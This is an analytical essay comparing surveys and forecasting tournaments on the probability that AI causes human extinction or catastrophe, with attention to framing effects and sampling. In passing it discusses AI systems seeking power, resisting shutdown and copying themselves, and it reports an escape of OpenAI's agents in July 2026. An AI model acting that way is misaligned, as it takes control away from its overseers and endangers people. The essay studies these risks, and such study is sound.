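The questions are vague, and Grace admits much of this. The main one combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who sees a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 9 percent chance that it leaves people alive but permanently powerless should answer 10 percent, and so should one who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment without it. Grace used the broader wording because she cares about any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, but she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in other risks,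 and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

Newspapers that report a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction therefore misstate what the survey found. Those figures may be an upper limit on the typical respondent's estimate of extinction risk, but the actual estimate could be much lower.

The complaint about mechanisms is weaker, because a doctor can estimate the chance that a patient will die within a year without saying which organ will fail. But the doctor can draw on the records of thousands of similar patients. AI researchers have no such records, so one who answers 5 percent without any route to extinction in mind may be reporting little more than a general feeling.

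One version of the survey's question named a mechanism, loss of control, and its median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the general version. This is odd, because extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction AI might cause, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The difference is also smaller than the medians make it look, since 51 percent of people gave 10 percent or more on the loss-of-control version and 47 percent did on the general one. Even so, the narrower question should have had clearly lower answers. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people tend to think that what they can easily imagine is more likely.

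The time limit had a more sensible effect. When the survey asked only about the next 100 years, 41 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent when there was no limit. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought the limit explained some of the difference between the versions, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

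The 2023 survey also asked respondents about two arguments behind concerns over AI. The median respondent gave Irving Good's idea that AI would speed up its own improvement an even chance of being broadly right. More than half thought Stuart Russell's worry, that a machine may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

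Respondents were more doubtful about the claim Hawking took from Steve Omohundro, that capable systems will try to gain resources and survive. The survey listed eleven traits and asked how likely each was to appear in some of the best AI systems in 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. That is still compatible with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, which would result if, for example, power-seeking had a 25 percent chance of appearing and led to disaster one time in five.

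Fifty-five percent of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. This supports Brooks and Andrew Ng to some degree. Many researchers evidently think the public is frightened for bad reasons, even though a majority of researchers see some risk of catastrophe themselves.

### Does 5 percent mean 5 percent?

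Another criticism is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. A researcher who thinks extinction has a one in a million chance may write 5 percent because it seems suitably small. Grace doubts that this happens often, since a person who wanted the smallest whole number would choose 0 or 1. She also points out that many respondents gave answers from 10 to 50 percent, and it would be strange if all of them meant something tiny.

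She is probably right that few people who write 5 percent mean one in a million. But they might easily mean 1 or 2 percent, which is a large difference for a risk of this kind. Respondents have no practice at telling a 2 percent chance of human extinction from a 5 percent one, because nobody ever finds out which was correct. Other researchers have found that the format of a question can change the general public's answers enormously, though AI researchers may be less easily swayed.

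The survey has its own example of this. On the five-outcome question in 2023, respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9 percent on average. Later in the survey, a random half of them answered the general version and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 16.2 percent on average. Most people would surely call extinction or permanent disempowerment extremely bad, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second, unless respondents feared AI systems that fall short of HLMI. A more likely explanation is that people remember the good outcomes when they have to divide 100 percent among five possibilities, but have nothing to weigh a disaster against when the question mentions only that.

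This doesn't show in the medians, which are both 5 percent. AI Impacts is right that the 5 percent median is robust across the different questions, but most people choose from a few round numbers, so two sets of answers can have the same median and still differ a great deal.

### Who paid for the survey?

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and both also fund work on reducing the risks of AI. In their journal paper, Grace and colleagues thank many people for their help, including Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who have both founded organisations that warn about those risks. A critic may reasonably suspect that nobody in this group would have welcomed a finding that AI researchers were unconcerned.

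Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to paying respondents, to reduce bias. She says it would be peculiar to spend $100,000 on removing bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders who paid to remove it.

This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but the organisers' interests can affect a survey without any dishonesty. They chose to ask three versions of a question about extinction. People with other worries might have asked three versions of a question about unemployment, and the headlines would have been different. When the survey asked about eleven possible dangers of the next thirty years, respondents were more concerned about some of them than about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In 2024, 83 percent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme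 concern, compared with 46 and 43 percent for the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. This ranking does not contradict the extinction answers, because "extreme concern" might mean that a danger is likely or that it would be terrible, but it suggests that most of these researchers would not bring up extinction first.

The best protection against bias from organisers with a stake in the results is that other people can check their work. AI Impacts has published the questions and anonymised data from its 2023 survey, so critics who think the analysis is slanted can redo it. Both the 2016 survey and the later paper also passed academic peer review.

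The respondent who regretted taking part may not have changed their mind about the answers, and may instead dislike how others use them. But the regret points to a weakness, because researchers who are asked for a number will usually give one, even if they had no opinion beforehand. At least 90 percent of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it. That is excellent for avoiding bias, but it also means that few people skipped a question when they had no idea of the answer.

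### Two dates for nearly the same event

The most serious doubt about the answers comes from a different part of the survey. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI), while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). Both groups were supposed to consider what would be possible, not whether anyone would actually replace the workers.

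| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In every round, the researchers put full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two should come at about the same time, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and if machines can do every task that a surgeon does, it's hard to see what would remain for the surgeon. If the wording causes the gap, it is the largest framing effect in the series.

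Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The automation group first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a judge will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in general. That would explain the gap without giving a reason to prefer either date.

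The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also uses the gap as an example of framing, but it wrongly describes HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Under that definition, a large gap would be reasonable, since matching typical workers in most professions is much easier than beating all workers in every one. The actual definition is about as demanding as full automation, so the gap remains puzzling.

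The dates also depended on whether people answered with a year or a probability. In the 2023 survey, some respondents named the year in which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of being possible, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others estimated the probability for each of a given set of years, and their answers put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends also combining the answers to the task and occupation questions, and showing how widely individual answers vary. That would be less misleading than the HLMI date alone, which people usually quote, but it would not explain why the different questions produced inconsistent answers.

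The extinction answers are not necessarily wrong by a similar amount, because a large error in a date may have only a small effect on a probability. For example, a researcher might think that only AI able to do all human work could cause extinction, and that such AI would have a 10 percent chance of doing so. If the word "tasks" leads her to give such AI an 80 percent chance of arriving within a century, she should put the extinction risk for that century at 8 percent. If the word "occupations" leads her to say 50 percent instead, she should put the risk at 5 percent. Her dates would be decades apart, but both of her extinction answers would be small but serious. The problem affects the five-outcome question even less, because respondents must assume that HLMI will exist when they answer it.

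The gap counts more against the idea that respondents are reporting a settled belief. They seem to build an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. There is no obvious reason they would do this for dates but not for extinction, which is further from anything they have studied. The three versions of the extinction question gave fairly similar results, but their wording is almost the same, so this was a fairly weak test of whether wording affects the answers. If AI Impacts had asked respondents for separate estimates of the chance that powerful AI would be built, that it would have the wrong goals and that people would fail to stop it, the product of the three answers might have been much less than 5 percent, or much more.

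Even if question wording strongly affected the answers, the surveys would still contradict the claim that AI researchers see no danger. Around half of the respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, on several versions of the question and in more than one year, and it is unlikely that they did so while thinking the chance was close to zero. Claims that the risk is 5 percent, or that it doubled in 2024, require the estimates to be accurate to within a few percentage points. Respondents' estimates of when machines would be able to do all human work differed by decades, so their extinction estimates are very unlikely to be that precise.

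## Do other surveys and forecasting panels agree?

Other groups agree with AI researchers that the risk is not zero, but they disagree widely about its size. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, close to the 5 percent that AI Impacts got from researchers a year later. Generalists with good forecasting records put it at about 0.4 percent. Leaders in AI safety gave 25 percent in 2026, though for a wider range of disasters. The organisers chose respondents in different ways and asked different questions. One experiment suggests that the answer format can affect the estimates even more.

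### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other long-run dangers, along with 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

Participants first made their forecasts in private and then revised them in teams. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants had to write out their reasons and that teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful. The winners got cash. By contrast, someone filling in an ordinary questionnaire may spend a minute on extinction and never has to defend the number.

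Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody will know for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was accurate. So the institute also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who did so best. It hopes that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events, but there is little evidence yet that this is true for distant events.

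The institute defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for disasters that AI causes:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
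| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by then. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, presumably because they expected some people to survive a nuclear war.

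The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Still, a figure like 0.38 percent is clearly not precise to two decimal places.

The experts also may not have been typical of their fields. Only about 30 answered the AI questions as specialists. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts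 willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to believe in unusual risks. This is speculation, but if true, it would have raised the experts' median.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, which may just show that they are a small community who talk to each other a lot.

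The two groups agreed much more about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the survey at the end of the tournament, when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. So a person can put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1 percent and still think that too few people are working on the risk.

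### Months of argument

The debate did little to bring the groups together. In their private forecasts at the start, the AI experts gave a median of 6 percent for AI extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end these had fallen to 3 percent and 0.38 percent. (The 6 percent is easy to confuse with another figure from the tournament, because experts of all kinds also gave 6 percent for extinction from any cause.)

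Whether the experts and superforecasters converged depends on the measure. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this change, since news about AI safety that year could also have reassured the experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

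Debate during the four months was intermittent, though. Participants exchanged written comments on a website and never had to meet. One recalled that his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Some exchanges also made no progress. Karger describes experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. So the tournament shows that this kind of argument rarely changes minds, though a better form of debate might.

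The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 short-range forecasts from the tournament and reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

The institute also recruited several hundred members of the public online, who knew little about the subject, and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 2 percent from AI and 5 percent from any cause. The AI figure fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters, so Karger's first thought was that he could have skipped the experts and just asked random people on the internet.

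The institute then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, including some very rare ones, and asked them again. This time their median estimate was 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. Their estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, though they had learned nothing new about AI.

The difference would matter a great deal to anyone using these numbers to set policy. In a world of eight billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

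One possible reading is that the lower figure is the true one, because the examples taught people how small a probability can be. Karger thinks many people can't tell 2 percent from 1 in 300,000 when they write down a low number. He recalls Lina Khan, who was chair of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission at the time, telling a journalist that she was an optimist about AI and then putting the chance of extinction at about 15 percent. Most people use percentages for things like elections and rain, where the chances are seldom below 1 in 100, so they may write "2 percent" to mean "very unlikely".

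But the examples probably distorted the answers too. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number on the new list. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than any of the examples shown. And 1 in 15 million is implausibly low for extinction from all causes combined, since the superforecasters put the chance from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000. So neither format showed what the public believed, and it is doubtful that most of these people had a particular number in mind.

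AI's share of the total extinction risk changed much less. People attributed two-fifths of the total to AI when they answered in percentages, and half when they had the examples. They seem to have had a rough sense of how dangerous AI is relative to other risks, but not of how dangerous any of them is in absolute terms.

Nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in 2024. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that even a smaller effect could make the original figures useless, as it would if the examples cut the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000.

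The critic is right that only an experiment can settle this, but the tournament's results are somewhat reassuring. The superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance of AI extinction by 2030, so they were willing to write down tiny probabilities and chose not to when they gave 0.38 percent for 2100. The AI experts also went well below 1 percent for 2030. We have no such reassurance about the 5 percent in the AI Impacts surveys, which could be a version of Khan's 15.

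### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the same institute began asking a standing panel questions about AI. The panel includes superforecasters, members of the public and more than 300 experts, such as computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists. In a round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

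In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if it is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert also attributed about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

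Both figures assume a particular pace of AI progress, so neither is the panel's overall estimate of the risk. If the experts think a moderate pace would be more dangerous than a slow one and less dangerous than a rapid one, their overall median must lie between 2 and 10 percent. Knowing how likely they think rapid progress is would help narrow that range, but the panel has not quite answered that question. In 2025 the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say, in 2030, that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers pointed out that it was a forecast of a vote.

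The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, without assuming any particular pace of progress. The panel's median expert is less worried, even when assuming extremely fast progress. The gap probably shows how much the tournament's figure depended on who signed up, rather than that experts have become less worried since 2022. The panel is made up mostly of different people, including many economists and policy specialists.

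A catastrophe of this kind could leave nine in ten people alive, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same ratio holds for the panel's experts, they would put extinction by 2100 at about 0.5 percent in the slow scenario and 2.5 percent in the rapid one. That is a rough guess, but it is probably closer to their views than a headline giving a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

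In a survey at the end of the tournament, participants also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters gave 1 percent and the AI experts gave 6 percent. Hadshar compares these with the same people's forecasts for extinction from AI, which were 0.225 and 2 percent, and concludes that the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled. But the survey question, as she quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. Superforecasters and experts had already given 1 and 6 percent for extinction from any cause, without assuming anything about AI. So some or all of the increase may come from the change in wording.

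The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The superforecasters, who were the least worried group in the tournament, were the most pessimistic here. They evidently expect AI to do serious damage but think humanity will survive it.

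A low threshold also helps explain a more alarming headline from the same month, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. It reports on a study in which MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic in the next five years. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give a high probability and still think extinction impossible.

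### What researchers name without prompting

These forecasters were all asked about disaster. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. More researchers mentioned hype than existential risk. The share who mentioned existential risk was about the same in universities as in companies.

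Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than her evidence, because people can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and still worry more about something else. All 3,718 researchers could believe in a 5 percent risk of extinction but name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. The survey would then show that extinction was nobody's main worry, while AI Impacts would still get a median of 5 percent from the same people.

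The 3.4 percent also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers, which she did mostly by hand. She put another 4 percent under "alignment and control" and 1 percent under "disempowerment". Some of these people were probably thinking of the same disasters that AI Impacts asks about. Counting all of them would bring the total to at most 8.4 percent.

The two surveys are compatible, but there is a slight tension between them. Someone who really believed that AI had a 10 percent chance of ending humanity would need a good reason to worry more about fake news. Some researchers may have such a reason, because they think the danger is far off or that they can do nothing about it. Karanam's result is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, and it adds a modest reason to doubt that they firmly believe the probabilities they state.

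The public doesn't often name AI as a likely cause of extinction either. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people, without prompting, to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9 percent of British adults would include AI, about as many as would include natural disasters.

### People who were already worried

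The highest estimates come from people who were already concerned about the risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of extinction risks, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent.

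The question did not mention AI. Most of the attendees surely had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of the probability they gave came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

The 25 percent is also of little use as an independent estimate of the risk, because the attendees had already chosen to work on preventing it. Their disagreement is more interesting. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent, even though they know the same arguments and often know each other.

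Results from smaller polls can vary widely depending on who is asked and how. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the host, reports a survey of 89 people in the audience. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from between 40 and 60 percent before the talk to between 60 and 80 percent afterwards. The paper acknowledges that the audience chose to come and may have felt some pressure to agree. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which rules out most ways governments might prevent a disaster.

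Before the talk, Soares and his host also asked the audience about the one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023, and 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In other polls, 70 percent of American voters agreed in 2023, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Opinion may have changed between the polls, but probably not enough to explain a difference of more than 50 points at the same university. A more likely explanation is that most of the audience were people who had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction.

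### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the main results, with one AI Impacts figure for comparison. It leaves out the surveys by MIT and University College London, whose results are not median probabilities of extinction or a comparable disaster.

| Population | Outcome | Time span | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
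| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Public, answering in percentages | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 2% |
| Same people, after seeing rare events | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2.13% |
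| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
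| Harvard audience, 2026, before the talk | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies go largely unimpeded | No limit | 40–60% |

The four rows about extinction from AI can be compared because they share an outcome and a date. They show a real disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters, but changing the answer format moved the public's figure by far more than the gap between those two groups. The four rows about the death of a tenth of humanity can also be compared, though each of the panel's figures assumes a particular pace of progress.

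The AI Impacts figure is higher than the tournament experts' 3 percent, but AI Impacts also counted disempowerment, so the two groups may agree about extinction. The safety leaders' outcome is broader still because it includes every cause, but the wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference between their 25 percent and the researchers' 5 percent. Tournament experts of all kinds put extinction from every cause at only 6 percent, so much of the remaining difference would have to come from disempowerment or from who was surveyed. The Harvard figure can't be compared with any other row.

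## Why do informed people give such different probabilities?

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from zero to near certainty. Some of this spread arises because people have different disasters and periods in mind. But when forecasters answered identical questions after two months of discussion, most of the disagreement remained. They disagreed about how fast the world can change and how much to trust arguments about things that have never happened. Some people worried about AI offer a simpler explanation, that the sceptics don't know the arguments.

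### Have the sceptics just not read enough?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those he emailed. Most of the people he wrote to had published at NeurIPS, but he also approached doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

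Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to believe that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

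These are tendencies, not two separate camps. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive and gather resources. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) The people who knew these terms least were also the least concerned. For example, the survey asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods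 for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those less familiar with the term, 41 percent thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true of some people, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. That is too little to justify calling the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern strong, as Field does in his conclusion.

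The safety researchers probably account for part of even this link. They know the terms from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. There were at most ten of them, but they could be a large share of the roughly 25 respondents who knew scalable oversight well. If all ten were in that group and none of them thought we can always turn an AI off, then about 27 percent of the other 15 or so did. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap between 15 and 41 percent by nearly half.

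A correlation also can't show whether reading about the danger made people worried or people who were already worried chose to read about it, just as they may choose to work on AI safety. People who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more often than people who can't, but that doesn't mean studying astrology would persuade everyone else.

A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so perhaps they worry because they don't know how the systems work. Rodney Brooks said much the same in 2017. Anyone who accepts Field's inference from his correlation should take this one seriously too, though neither inference is reliable.

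One part of the survey could have shown whether learning the arguments makes people worry, or whether people inclined to worry are more likely to learn them. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If people are calm because they don't know the arguments, the first three texts should have made them more worried. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only slight evidence against Field's explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text. A fair test would give sceptics far more time with the arguments.

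### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to that test in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its forecasting tournament. The study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. A version of the study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

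In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In this one, participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well.

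The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or any collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would not count.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
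| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
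| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics barely changed their forecasts, so unfamiliarity can't explain why these particular people were sceptical. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, so they were reacting more to the news than to the sceptics.

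This lack of movement is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who took part in such projects described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and the rest said it was complicated.

The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided opinion is in general. The sceptics also disagreed among themselves. Their final forecasts ranged from one in a million to 2 percent, a factor of 20,000, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170. Not all of the sceptics were relaxed about the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

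### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds, and made forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how far its answer would move a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, weighted by how likely that person thought each answer was. An event that would greatly change the estimate therefore still scores low if nobody expects it to happen.

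Much of what people argue about in public wouldn't change the median estimate on either side. Examples include faster economic growth in the United States and AI systems that write journal articles and best-selling apps.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if this happened, but gave it only a 1 percent chance of happening. The median worried participant gave it a 25 percent chance, and would lower their risk estimate from 25 to about 23 percent if it did not happen. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from worried participants slightly lowering their estimates if no group reaches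 that conclusion.

This question would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, partly because the sceptics started so low. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because their possible future estimates have to average out to the present one. The organisers also didn't ask about several alarming answers coming in together, which might move people much further. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not settle METR's question, because a yes also requires models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But a sceptic who gave a yes a 1 percent chance in 2023 should probably give it more now.

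Other questions mattered to only one side, or hardly at all to the other. The median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25 to 2 percent if there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate, because they had never found the theoretical problem very convincing. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone will develop a technology capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI will swing an election on its own initiative.

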